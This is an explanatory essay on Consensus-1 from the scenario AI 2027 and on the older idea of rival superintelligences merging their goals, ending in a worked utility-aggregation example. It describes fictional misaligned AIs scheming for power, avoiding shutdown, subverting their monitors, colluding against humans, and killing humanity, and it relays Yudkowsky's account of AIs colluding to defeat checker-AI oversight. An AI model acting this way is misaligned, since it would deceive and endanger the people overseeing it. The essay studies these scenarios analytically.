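# Consensus-1 and the merging of goals between rival superintelligences in AI 2027

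## What is Consensus-1, and how does it come about in AI 2027?

Consensus-1 is a fictional AI in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. In the story, the United States and China each come to depend on a superhuman AI that secretly has its own aims. Neither AI wants a war with the other, so together they design Consensus-1, give it goals that combine theirs, and let it replace them both. It wipes out humanity the following year. The idea of AIs merging their goals is older than the story. Writers on AI also call it a value handshake, an agreement between superintelligences to merge their values, usually in proportion to their strength.

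The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. They worked forward from the present one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the autumn of 2027 the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The group wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, but they recommend neither.

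The title has misled people about the date. In a note of 22 November 2025, the authors explained that 2027 had been their modal, or single most likely, year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across the board). Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 at publication and the end of 2030 by January 2026, and his own as 2031 and then the start of 2035. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its dates slightly earlier. These changes have little bearing on Consensus-1, which depends on what superintelligences would do once they exist. The authors openly acknowledge how much they are guessing about that. They compare it to predicting the chess moves of a much stronger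 player, and say they chose a concrete story because an abstract one would have lost most of its value.

### Some terms

AI 2027 defines a *superintelligence* as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027.

An AI is *misaligned* when it has goals its developers did not intend. In AI 2027, the developers write down what they want in a document called the Spec and train their models to internalize it, but they cannot reliably look inside a model to check whether the training worked. Misalignment comes in degrees. Agent-3 tells people what they like to hear but does not plot anything. Its successor, Agent-4, knows that its goals differ from the company's and schemes to achieve them.

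A *utility function* gives each outcome a numerical score, and an agent with one prefers whichever option has the higher expected score. Say an AI scores ruling the world alone at 10, sharing it at 6 and being destroyed at 0. A war with even odds of ruling alone or being destroyed has an expected score of 5, so this AI would rather share. AI 2027 does not specify a utility function for any AI in the race ending, and instead describes the AIs more loosely in terms of drives, goals and values.

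A *singleton* is a single decision-maker with no rival able to oppose it. By the end of the story Consensus-1 is one.

### The race ending

OpenBrain, the leading American AI company in the story, uses its AIs mainly to speed up its own AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about 50 times as fast. Its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. The copies work so closely together that Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the whole collective as one actor, "Agent-4". Individual copies do not mind being shut down, because this happens all the time in the course of the work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence.

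Nobody at OpenBrain gave Agent-4 these aims on purpose. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the process could not tell honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 ended up with habits that training had rewarded, such as writing code that works, finding problems quickly, not wasting computing power, and, less openly, gathering knowledge and power. In a box on Agent-4's psychology, AI 2027 summarizes these as a wish to keep doing AI research, to gain more knowledge and influence, and to avoid losing power or being shut down. In the scenario, Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humans want, though Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a footnote that they find it quite plausible that it would care about people to some extent.

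OpenBrain's safety team notices that something is wrong, and a whistleblower leaks its memo to the press. A joint committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 anyway, and the scenario's "race" ending starts from that vote.

Agent-4's main job is now to design its own successor, so it faces the problem its makers failed to solve, how to build a smarter AI that wants what its builder wants. It has far more research labour than they had, but labour alone won't settle which of its conflicting preferences are its "real" goals and which are urges it would rather not have, or only means to something else. Agent-4 mostly puts this question off. It designs Agent-5 around one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is to gather power and resources and remove threats so that the Agent-4 collective can go on growing and flourishing in whatever ways it wants,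 with the details to be worked out later.

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in a footnote that Agent-5 and Agent-4 do not have the same goal. Agent-5 has a short, clean goal that refers to Agent-4. Agent-4 keeps its mess of drives, heuristics and ideals, and still has plenty of philosophy and "soul-searching" to do about them.

Agent-5 is ready in November 2027. Agent-4 makes it by working out how its own network functions and rewriting much of that network as readable, though very long, code. Officials, generals and members of Congress soon talk to Agent-5 for hours a day. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field, controls all of OpenBrain's computing power, and has completely subverted the system meant to monitor it.

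Only DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, really understands what is going on. In early 2028 it is at most mildly superhuman, but it is suspicious of its adversary and recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself if it had the chance. Its own goals are also misaligned, and they differ somewhat from Agent-5's, so the two "aren't trivially allies". They still agree to support one another's interests against the humans. AI 2027 covers this pact in half a sentence, without setting out its terms or explaining what would stop either AI from breaking it.

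The AIs then speed up the arms race. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AIs plan production. By the end of 2028 these zones produce a million robots a month, and by 2029 both countries have swarms of killer drones and new missiles.

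In 2029, the American and Chinese governments publicly agree to stop their arms buildup and use AI peacefully for everyone's benefit. To make the deal hold, the two superintelligences propose replacing themselves with a "consensus" successor that will desire the success and flourishing of America, China and everyone else. The two nations' AIs jointly design this successor and the hardware it runs on. Under international monitoring, America then ceremoniously replaces every chip that runs Agent-5, and China does the same with the chips that run its own AI.

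AI 2027 describes the actual deal as a genuine compromise between the two misaligned AIs, which would rather settle than go to war. Consensus-1 "inherits the distorted values of both parents", and nothing is left that could oppose it. The governments had expected an AI with merged goals, but they were mistaken about whose goals would be merged.

Consensus-1 waits unusually long by human standards before it attacks, because it cares a great deal about succeeding reliably and every month of growth makes success more certain. Kokotajlo and colleagues had explained Agent-5's similar patience by noting that such an AI loses only a tiny fraction of the reachable universe if it delays a few years, but could lose everything if a coup fails. While Consensus-1 waits, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and most people conclude that somebody must have solved alignment. By early 2030, the robot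 economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. For about three months, Consensus-1 builds around the remaining humans. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through the major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies.

### The box on coordination technology

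In a box next to the pact of 2028, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that two AIs that don't trust each other could accept a common successor once superalignment, the problem of steering AIs much smarter than oneself, is solved. Someone with that solution can make a superintelligence follow a given document, which could be one company's Spec or a treaty between two powers. AI 2027 describes this step as impossible today but easy once the technical problem is solved.

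By November 2027 in the story, Agent-5 has worked out how to build a next-generation system aligned to itself. AI 2027 doesn't say whether DeepCent-2 has done the same. This matters because the arrangement depends on each side checking a design that its rival helped to draw up, and an AI can't do that if it can't tell what goals the design will produce.

AI 2027 describes the successor in one sentence, which allows two designs. The new superintelligence might carry out a compromise between the interests of both parties, or it might be an AI that must always obey the treaty they agreed on. The first comes closest to what can be called a *blended successor*, which itself wants a mixture of what its parents wanted. The second is a *treaty-bound successor*, whose goal is to carry out a written agreement between its parents. The two might behave identically as long as events stay within what the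 parents foresaw. But suppose the parents agree on how to divide the asteroids, and their successor then discovers a source of energy that neither of them had thought of. A blended successor would weigh the new option by its own mixed wants, while a treaty-bound one would have to interpret the treaty.

Consensus-1 in the race ending looks like the blended kind, because it "inherits" values and the public hears that it will "desire" the good of both countries. But *AI 2027* uses the name loosely. In the slowdown ending, the primary imperative of an AI also called Consensus-1 is to enforce a treaty. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a 2026 scenario from the same organisation, uses the name again.

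The changeover happens in stages while each side monitors the other. If one side defects when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI, plus all of its adversary's infrastructure. Once the new AI runs most of a country's infrastructure, it will also track down any data centres the country has hidden. AI 2027 argues that neither side therefore needs to trust the other.

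### Whom Consensus-1 serves

In the main text, Consensus-1 inherits its parents' values. Kokotajlo and colleagues restate this in a footnote to that sentence, where Consensus-1 serves the interests of its parents, Agent-5 and DeepCent's equivalent, and Agent-5 in turn serves the interests of Agent-4. They borrow the term "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it means a generation able to shape all later ones as it likes. The conditioners are the Agent-4 collective and its counterparts in China in the race ending, and the human committee that oversees OpenBrain in the slowdown ending.

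Inheriting an agent's values is different from serving its interests. If Consensus-1 literally inherits what Agent-5 wanted, then the American part of its goals is to make the world safe for Agent-4. But Agent-4 had not finished deciding what it wanted, so Consensus-1 would have to keep consulting it or finish deciding on its behalf. AI 2027 doesn't mention whether any copies of Agent-4 are still running once America has changed its chips, so it's hard to know which is intended.

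AI 2027 no longer raises this question in its closing paragraphs, where Agent-4's drives are definite enough to shape the whole planet. By 2035 the Earth's surface has become "Agent-4's version of utopia", covered in data centres, laboratories and particle colliders that do enormously successful research. Bioengineered creatures, as far from humans as corgis are from wolves, sit in something like offices, look at readouts and excitedly approve of everything. This too satisfies some of Agent-4's drives, since it often had to impress automated evaluators in training. Even the Earth's fate depends on the American AI's preferences. AI 2027 adds in a footnote on space colonisation that if the planet is somehow special to Agent-4, Consensus-1 can preserve it and take its raw materials from Mercury and the asteroids.

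AI 2027 covers China's share of the outcome only in a footnote, where Kokotajlo and colleagues clarify that Agent-4's counterpart there also has a place in the utopia, possibly with slightly different drives. They left out the details because "it didn't seem important". That is reasonable for a forecast of what happens to people, who die under either set of drives. But it omits the part of the outcome that matters most for whether two sets of goals can merge. The Earth of 2035, as they describe it, could also be a world in which Agent-5 had fought DeepCent-2 and won.

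The race ending of AI 2027 also doesn't give the *weights*, the numbers that set how much each parent's utility function counts in the combined one, or any indication of how the two AIs would have arrived at them. DeepCent-2 was the weaker AI in early 2028, and in August 2027 China had about 10% of the world's AI computing power against OpenBrain's 20%, so a bargain in proportion to strength would presumably have favoured Agent-5.

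AI 2027 also doesn't specify what DeepCent-2 wants, beyond describing its goals as misaligned and "somewhat different". In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 wants power, computing capacity and the kinds of information that helped it solve tasks in training. If it wants the same things in the race ending, the two AIs behind Consensus-1 have similar goals, which would make their merger a fairly easy case. Even so, two AIs that each want their own collective to grow can come into conflict over every chip.

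The largest gap in AI 2027's account is how the two AIs are combined. The closest hint is a much earlier footnote on why Agent-4 has an easier time aligning its successor than humans would. Agent-4 can explore designs that contain literal copies of itself. Perhaps Consensus-1 contains copies of both parents, which have to settle every decision between themselves. Or perhaps it has a single utility function, a weighted sum of its parents' functions, and retains nothing else of either. These would be very different machines, but the sentence about inherited values fits both.

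## Where does the idea of merging AIs' goals come from?

On 16 July 2008 Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for the Bitcoin forerunner b-money, suggested that two AIs could cooperate by building a third one to replace them both. He was writing to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had started. The basic idea has changed little since then, but later writers named it, gave new reasons why AIs might want to do it, and described some unpleasant consequences for people.

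### Merging as an alternative to trade

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce their contracts, and miss some opportunities because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on what economists call agency costs. Managers and employees don't want exactly what the owners want, so for as long as the company exists, the owners pay for supervision and still lose something to people who act in their own interest.

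Two AIs have the same choice, but Dai thought merging might suit them much better. By merging he meant something like building a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it all their information and physical assets. The new AI would have no private interests to pursue at their expense, so they wouldn't have to supervise it afterwards. They would only need to check once, while building it, that it will pursue the function they agreed on.

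He added in brackets that this seems much easier than verifying what source code an existing AI is running, and much of the later literature relies on that remark. He didn't explain why, but the reason is probably that an AI that is already running can show its rival one program while it runs another, and the rival can't easily tell. When a new AI is built, both parties can watch every part go in. In AI 2027, the two AIs likewise design new hardware along with Consensus-1.

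Later accounts credit Tim Freeman, another SL4 contributor, as well as Dai with proposing this. In the debates that followed, supporters spelled out the steps. The two AIs send each other proposals for a joint decision procedure until they agree on one. They build a new AI together, and each monitors the work to make sure the new AI implements that procedure. Then they transfer their resources to it and shut themselves down.

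A sceptic wanted something more rigorous than this: two small programs that could do it in a tournament that a programmer could write that day. The answer was a game with an imaginary "joint secure construction service". Each player gives the service a program, and the service builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player can then hand its resources to a machine, which makes that player's moves from then on. Suppose everyone submits the same program, which cooperates if all the players have handed over their resources and otherwise defects. Then a player who holds back gets mutual defection instead of mutual cooperation, so nobody gains by holding back. The game is a fair model of why AIs would go through with a merger once they could trust the builder. But it assumes a trustworthy builder, and in AI 2027 that trust has to come from replacing chips in stages while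 each side watches the other.

Dai concluded from this that, "if this analysis is correct", any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton to get the most out of cooperation. He thought the singleton would maximise a weighted average of all the original utility functions.

Dai also saw where the process might get stuck. Some minds may be unable to merge but able to modify themselves. A group of them could agree to rewrite themselves to maximise the same combined function, with a trusted third party to verify that each has done so. Dai called these groups "borgs", after the collective in *Star Trek*. As the borgs absorb one another, fewer third parties remain, and when only two borgs are left, nobody else can verify that they have kept an agreement. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are in this position when they make their deal. But Dai's worry was about minds that rewrite themselves, whereas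 Consensus-1 is a new AI that both parties build together. They can therefore check it themselves, provided that the weaker one can understand what it is inspecting.

Dai's message made two other qualifications that anticipate later arguments. He noted that a merged AI would combine its parents' beliefs about probabilities as well as their utility functions. He also acknowledged having argued against treating an intelligence as a process that optimises for something, since an AI might also want answers to philosophical questions, and it's unclear what it would be maximising there. He replied that an AI could satisfy goals of that sort first and then treat the rest as optimisation. In AI 2027, by contrast, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 before it has worked out most of its own philosophy.

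The word *singleton* comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* lists problems that a single decision-maker could solve, which might give rivals a reason to want one. Arms races are costly even when they don't end in war. A race to colonise space could "burn up our cosmic commons", which a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts will happen if no singleton exists. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how a world that starts out with several superintelligent systems could still end up with a singleton. One of them might make a second technological leap, large enough to give it a decisive advantage over the rest. Another route is "unification by treaty".

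The parties to a treaty can keep their original goals, as long as something holds them to the terms. So Bostrom's route leads most naturally to a successor bound by a treaty, while Dai's weighted average describes one with blended goals. AI 2027 covers both in a single sentence, perhaps because it draws on two traditions that had never been clearly separated.

### The values handshake

The name first appeared in Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, which he wrote in about 2012 and reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017. In the story, a newly built superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up more than two billion years ago and works out that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind. Any older one would have an unbeatable lead, so 9-tsiak decides to negotiate the terms of its surrender in advance. It simulates the older rival to negotiate with it, and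 threatens to build weapons that would ruin whole regions of space.

The simulated rival, Older Brother, replies that it went through the same reasoning when it woke up, because even the oldest superintelligence can't know that it is the oldest. All of them therefore have a reason to promise that whichever is stronger will protect the weaker one's values, within reason. Some might go further and perform a "values handshake", in which both adopt the "vector average" of their two value systems, like an arrow halfway between two others. Older Brother says both sides gain from this because most value systems aren't direct opposites. Each exchanges a fifty percent chance of annihilation for near-certainty that its values will survive, though it must also serve the other's values. Others might agree to leave the weaker party alone in its own star system.

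Dai's message doesn't contain this argument about insurance. The story, in turn, has nothing like Dai's joint construction. 9-tsiak makes its bargain with a simulation, and the parties keep to it because of promises and threats between minds that may never meet.

Alexander gave a more concrete version of the idea in his essay "The Hour I First Believed", published on 1 April 2018. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, uses a passage from the essay to explain the term in its reference entry. In the passage, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, they could fight, but either might be destroyed, and both would have to spend resources on weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left so weak that a third party could destroy it. The loser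 might do something terrible before it is destroyed, such as triggering a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. If both AIs can predict who would win, they don't need to fight.

Rival superintelligences could also divide the universe. Alexander argues that if they trusted each other, they would find it more attractive to merge into one that shares the values of both "in proportion to their strength". If the paperclip AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and both sides agree on the odds, they might both rewrite themselves as a child superintelligence that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The passage doesn't specify what that ratio measures.

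Alexander claims that merging has two advantages over giving each AI half of the universe. The first is efficiency. Suppose one region is better for making paperclips and another for thumbtacks. If the AIs divide space down the middle, each will own some material that would be more useful to the other, and they will have to trade. A merged AI can put everything to its best use straight away. The second advantage is that a merged AI can present a united front to a third party.

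The efficiency argument restates Dai's point about the costs of trade, so it weakens as those costs fall. If the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI could swap regions easily, they would end up with nearly the same arrangement without merging. The united front is a bigger advantage, because the two halves of a merged AI, unlike allies, can't desert each other under pressure, at least if the merger is real. But Alexander's proposal is for superintelligences that already trust each other, and Dai's joint construction was supposed to explain how they would come to do so.

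LessWrong defines values handshakes as "a proposed form of trade between superintelligences". The definition is a little odd because Dai had presented merging as the alternative to trade, though each AI does give up something to get something. People also write "value handshake".

Issawiki's page on *The Hour I First Believed* says the passage comes from an essay about cooperation across the whole multiverse, and suggests that Alexander chose April Fool's Day to give himself plausible deniability. It also quotes a remark that if possible worlds can trade with each other, and agents who know each other's source code ought to cooperate, then perhaps all sufficiently intelligent and reflective agents everywhere should adopt a single compromise set of preferences. Consensus-1 merges the goals of only two AIs, which are on the same planet and can inspect each other's work.

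### What merging would mean for people

The example of paperclips and thumbtacks leaves out the people who live in the universe that the AIs are converting. Dai considered them in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). He wrote that people had discussed merging "at least since 2009", though his own record puts it a year earlier, but that he wasn't sure they had recognised the implications.

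Robin Hanson compared life among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values, only to respect their property. He argued that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect us, we could live comfortably off our savings, so it makes sense to help today's legal institutions survive into the age of AI. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their utility functions would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect us. He concluded that trying to preserve our institutions for that purpose would probably be futile.

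AI 2027's race ending could illustrate this. In 2029 people are in effect retired, since robots do the work and poverty is over. They have no claim on Consensus-1 that any other AI has an interest in upholding. If Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 had stayed separate and relied on a shared system of property rights to avoid conflict, killing the humans and taking their property might have set a precedent that worried both AIs. That would have given people little protection, and the two AIs could have agreed on an exception.

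The other consequence is a problem for people who work on AI safety. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets humans shut down or change both it and its successors. Dai pointed out that a corrigible AI would seemingly be unable to merge with one that isn't corrigible, or isn't in the same way. Suppose the American AI in the story did answer to Washington, and it proposed a merger to DeepCent-2. If Washington could alter the successor, DeepCent-2 would be putting its own share of the goals in American hands. If Washington couldn't, the American AI would have helped to build a successor outside human control, which a corrigible AI must not do. The merger fails in both cases. If the ability to merge is a large part of what makes an AI competitive, making an AI corrigible also puts it at a disadvantage against AIs that are not.

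This seems right for a successor that blends the AIs' goals, but it may not hold for one bound by a treaty. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, an AI called Elara-3 that is loyal to the United States makes a deal with two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2. Deep-2 gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for America and its allies. Elara-3 reports the negotiations to the White House, which accepts the terms, and the three AIs then design a Consensus-1 to enforce them. Each party keeps its own goals, so in principle Americans could keep correcting Elara-3 without affecting anyone else's share, but they couldn't correct Consensus-1. That is still a large concession, but smaller than the one Dai had in mind.

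Much of this depends on the premise that AIs will coordinate easily. Readers objected that powerful AIs might have no explicit utility functions to combine, and Dai fell back on a more general argument. He argued that designers will be able to search a far larger range of possible minds than biological evolution did. Some of those minds are bound to coordinate much better than people do, and designers will look for them because coordination is a competitive advantage. One objector answered that evolution doesn't always reward cooperation, because organisms do better if they enjoy its benefits without cooperating themselves. Dai replied that he meant only cooperation with a mechanism to make it mutual. That answers the objection, but his general argument then depends on whether AIs can find such a mechanism, so it gives the premise less independent support than it first appears to.

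Another early reply compared AIs to the European powers, which fought each other constantly yet divided much of the world between them fairly peacefully. A Native American who expected to benefit from whatever laws kept the peace in Europe would have been disastrously wrong. The reply predicted that people would one day be just as baffled to find that AIs with different designs and owners, under explicit orders to compete, had made a deal that excluded humans.

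Yudkowsky made a similar prediction in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He argued that people can't take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences because they can't reason reliably about the superintelligences' code. If twenty superintelligences with different utility functions shared a world with humanity, he thought the natural result would be that they cooperate with each other but not with us.

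Yudkowsky was arguing against safety plans in which humans have one AI check the work of another. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its design, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. He also gave a simpler version that doesn't need decision theory. The designer hides among its plans a program for another superintelligence that would split the universe between the two AIs, written so that a superhuman checker can tell what it would do. The checker reads the code and approves the design.

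Of all the earlier texts, this one is closest to the situation in AI 2027. Two misaligned AIs work for people who rely on them, and they settle on a successor whose real purpose those people can't identify. But Yudkowsky's successor is hidden inside something else, whereas Consensus-1 replaces its predecessors at a public ceremony, and people are deceived only about its goals. Yudkowsky's two AIs also don't blend their values, and they don't need to communicate.

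### The evidence that AI 2027 drew on these texts

None of AI 2027's authors seems to have said publicly where Consensus-1 came from, so we can only infer that it came from these texts. The inference is fairly safe for the general idea, because at least two of the authors had come across that idea years before.

Alexander had been writing about values handshakes since about 2012, and he rewrote the scenario's prose. He may have influenced its wording. In his essay, two "parent intelligences" produce a "child superintelligence", and in AI 2027 Consensus-1 inherits the values of "both parents". I think this is weak evidence, since many writers would use the same metaphor. He also joined to improve the group's existing material, so the plot may already have contained the deal.

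Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, knew Dai's version of the argument about merging five years before the scenario came out. His March 2020 essay "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover", about how small Spanish and Portuguese forces overcame much larger societies, links to Dai's 2019 post. This doesn't show that he had the argument in mind when he wrote the race ending.

The group's tabletop exercises are another possible source. In his remarks on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Kokotajlo says its few months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty are a bit too fast and too optimistic, but that things like this happen "quite often" in the exercises his group runs. So the players may have come up with the idea of a jointly built enforcer themselves, under pressure to end a crisis that neither side could win. If they did, that would be only mild evidence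 that the idea is a natural one, because people who play superintelligences in a wargame have probably read some of the same essays.

The follow-up scenario can't settle the matter either, because its author admits he "stole" the Consensus-1 idea from AI 2027. He says he first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty in the interests of many nations, and ran into problems with both. He was surprised to finish so close to AI 2027's slowdown ending, and couldn't tell whether this was due to his own lack of imagination or to "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".

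Earlier in the same scenario, Agent-4 and the Chinese AI Deep-1 join forces in what the author compares to a "corporate merger". Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work side by side throughout the Chinese company, and neither defects, because neither could seize power alone. Like the two companies Dai started from, the partners keep their separate goals and have to go on relying on each other. Dai thought AIs could improve on this arrangement by building a third AI.

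## What does it mean to add two sets of goals together?

Dai's third AI would maximise a weighted average of its parents' utility functions, while Alexander's child superintelligence would make paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. These are usually different machines. An AI that weights paperclips at 0.6 and thumbtacks at 0.4 may well make only paperclips. What it makes depends on how quickly each parent's gains in utility shrink as it gets more of what it wants, and on the units used to measure each parent's utility.

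Economists worked out the relevant mathematics in the 1950s to study how a society should weigh its members' preferences and how two people should split the gains from a bargain. It assumes little about the parties except that their preferences are consistent, so it applies to AIs with strange goals as well as to people.

### What a utility function measures

Utility numbers summarise how an agent chooses between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) shows how to construct them with an example about fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas most, coconuts least, and strawberries somewhere in between. The banana is given a utility of 1 and the coconut 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that pays a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. At one particular probability they won't mind which they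 get, and that probability is the utility of the strawberry. If it's 50%, the strawberry's utility is halfway between the other two. If the person would give up the strawberry for a slim chance of a banana, its utility is close to the coconut's.

The same procedure works for a paperclip AI with 100 units of matter, each of which makes one clip. Set 100 clips at 1 and no clips at 0. If the AI doesn't mind whether it gets 50 clips for certain or a coin flip between 100 and none, then 50 clips have a utility of 0.5. If it treats all such gambles in this way, its utility is *linear*, and the hundredth clip is worth as much to it as the first. Another AI might hold out for a 71% chance of 100 clips before giving up 50 certain ones. Its utility could be the *square root* of the number of clips, so that each extra clip is worth less than the one before. With *logarithmic* utility, extra clips lose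 value faster still. Every doubling is worth the same amount, and having no clips at all is infinitely bad, so the AI would refuse any gamble that might leave it with none. (Strictly, that breaks one of the theory's axioms, so logarithmic utility only makes sense for an AI that is sure of having something.)

These three AIs want different things, because they would accept different gambles. The endpoints of the scale, however, were an arbitrary choice. Other endpoints would multiply every utility by the same positive number and add the same constant, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does with temperatures, and the agent would make the same choices. Hilary Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* gives the general rule: if *u* describes an agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Doubling all of the thumbtack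 AI's utilities therefore changes nothing about what it wants. It also makes no sense to ask whether it wants tacks more than the paperclip AI wants clips until somebody chooses a way to line up the two scales.

One axiom of the theory, *independence*, causes trouble later on. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers one prospect to another, mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both doesn't change which it prefers. So an agent that maximises expected utility always likes at least one of two outcomes at least as much as a coin flip between them.

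### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved that anyone who combines several agents' preferences consistently must, in effect, add up their utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was thinking about the welfare of a society, and the combined preferences were those of a person judging what was good for everyone. In a merger, they are the successor's. The theorem then needs three assumptions:

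1. Both parents maximise expected utility.
2. The merged AI maximises expected utility.
3. The merged AI respects unanimity. If both parents consider one prospect at least as good as another, so does the merged AI, and if one of them also strictly prefers it, the merged AI strictly prefers it too.

All three AIs must also assign the same probabilities to the same events, which rivals might not do. If these conditions hold, the merged AI's utility function is a weighted sum of its parents' utility functions, with positive weights.

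The proof is short if each parent cares only about its own product. Consider two bets on a fair coin, adapted from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's argument about fruit. In the first, heads brings 30 clips and 20 tacks, and tails brings nothing. In the second, heads brings 30 clips and tails brings 20 tacks. The paperclip AI is indifferent between the bets because both give it an even chance of 30 clips, and the thumbtack AI is indifferent because both give it an even chance of 20 tacks. The merged AI must therefore be indifferent too. Since it maximises expected utility, its utility for "30 clips and 20 tacks" plus its utility for "nothing" must equal its utility for "30 clips alone" plus its utility for "20 tacks alone". If we set the utility of nothing at zero, the merged AI's utility for having both is the sum of its utilities for having each alone.

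It remains to work out how the merged AI scores clips alone. The thumbtack AI has no opinion about gambles that involve only clips, so the merged AI has to rank them exactly as the paperclip AI does. It must therefore use the paperclip AI's own utility function, up to a multiplier. The same goes for tacks. Those two multipliers are the weights:

merged utility = *w*₁ × (paperclip AI's utility) + *w*₂ × (thumbtack AI's utility)

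Harsanyi originally assumed a weaker form of unanimity, and noted that ruling out negative weights takes an extra postulate. Without it, a merged AI could treat every thumbtack as bad. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add that his proof implicitly assumed any outcome for one party could be combined with any outcome for the other. That isn't true of two AIs competing for the same matter, since they can't each have all of it. But an AI can also have preferences about impossible outcomes, and mathematicians have since proved a version of the theorem without this assumption, though the weights may not be unique.

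Versions of the theorem also hold under weaker assumptions. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that if a merged utility function may violate unanimity by up to a small margin, it still lies within half that margin of a weighted sum. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) allows the parties to be undecided. Each party has a set of utility functions and prefers one prospect to another only when all of them agree. For every way of picking one function from each party's set, there is then a weighted sum for the group. This is relevant to Agent-4, which builds its successor before deciding which of its drives are its real goals. Two undecided AIs could still merge, although their successor might inherit much of their indecision.

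Two misaligned AIs designing their own replacement would have a reason to accept the assumptions, because a successor that breaks them will sometimes take one option when both AIs prefer another. A LessWrong essay, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, makes this argument about an AI meant to act for all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's idea that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The essay argues that if such an AI maximises expected utility but not a weighted sum of people's utilities, it will sometimes take one option when everybody prefers another.

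But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Any pair of positive weights is consistent with it, and a weight has no meaning on its own, because rescaling one parent's utilities changes the weight's effect.

### Dividing 100 units of matter

Suppose a merged AI has 100 units of matter, each of which can become one paperclip or one thumbtack. It gives the paperclip AI's utility a weight of 0.6 and the thumbtack AI's a weight of 0.4. For now, each original AI's utility is the number of the items it wants, or the square root or logarithm of that number.

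If both utilities are linear, each unit of matter scores 0.6 as a clip and 0.4 as a tack. Every unit therefore becomes a clip, for a total score of 60. A 60-40 split would score only 52.

With square-root utilities, the first few tacks add more to the score than the last few clips. The merged AI therefore shifts matter towards tacks until one more tack would add as much as one more clip. This happens when 0.6 divided by the square root of the number of clips equals 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of tacks. The ratio of clips to tacks is then 1.5 squared, or 2.25, so the AI makes about 69 clips and 31 tacks.

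With logarithmic utilities, the AI does best when 0.6 divided by the number of clips equals 0.4 divided by the number of tacks. It therefore makes 1.5 times as many clips as tacks, or 60 clips and 40 tacks. Of the three cases, only this one gives Alexander's 60-40 mix.

Doubling the thumbtack AI's utilities would change none of its preferences, and it would still take and refuse exactly the same gambles. But the merged AI would then effectively use weights of 0.6 and 0.8.

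| Both parents' utility | Clips and tacks, original scale | Clips and tacks, thumbtack scale doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 and 0 | 0 and 100 |
| Square root | 69 and 31 | 36 and 64 |
| Logarithmic | 60 and 40 | 43 and 57 |

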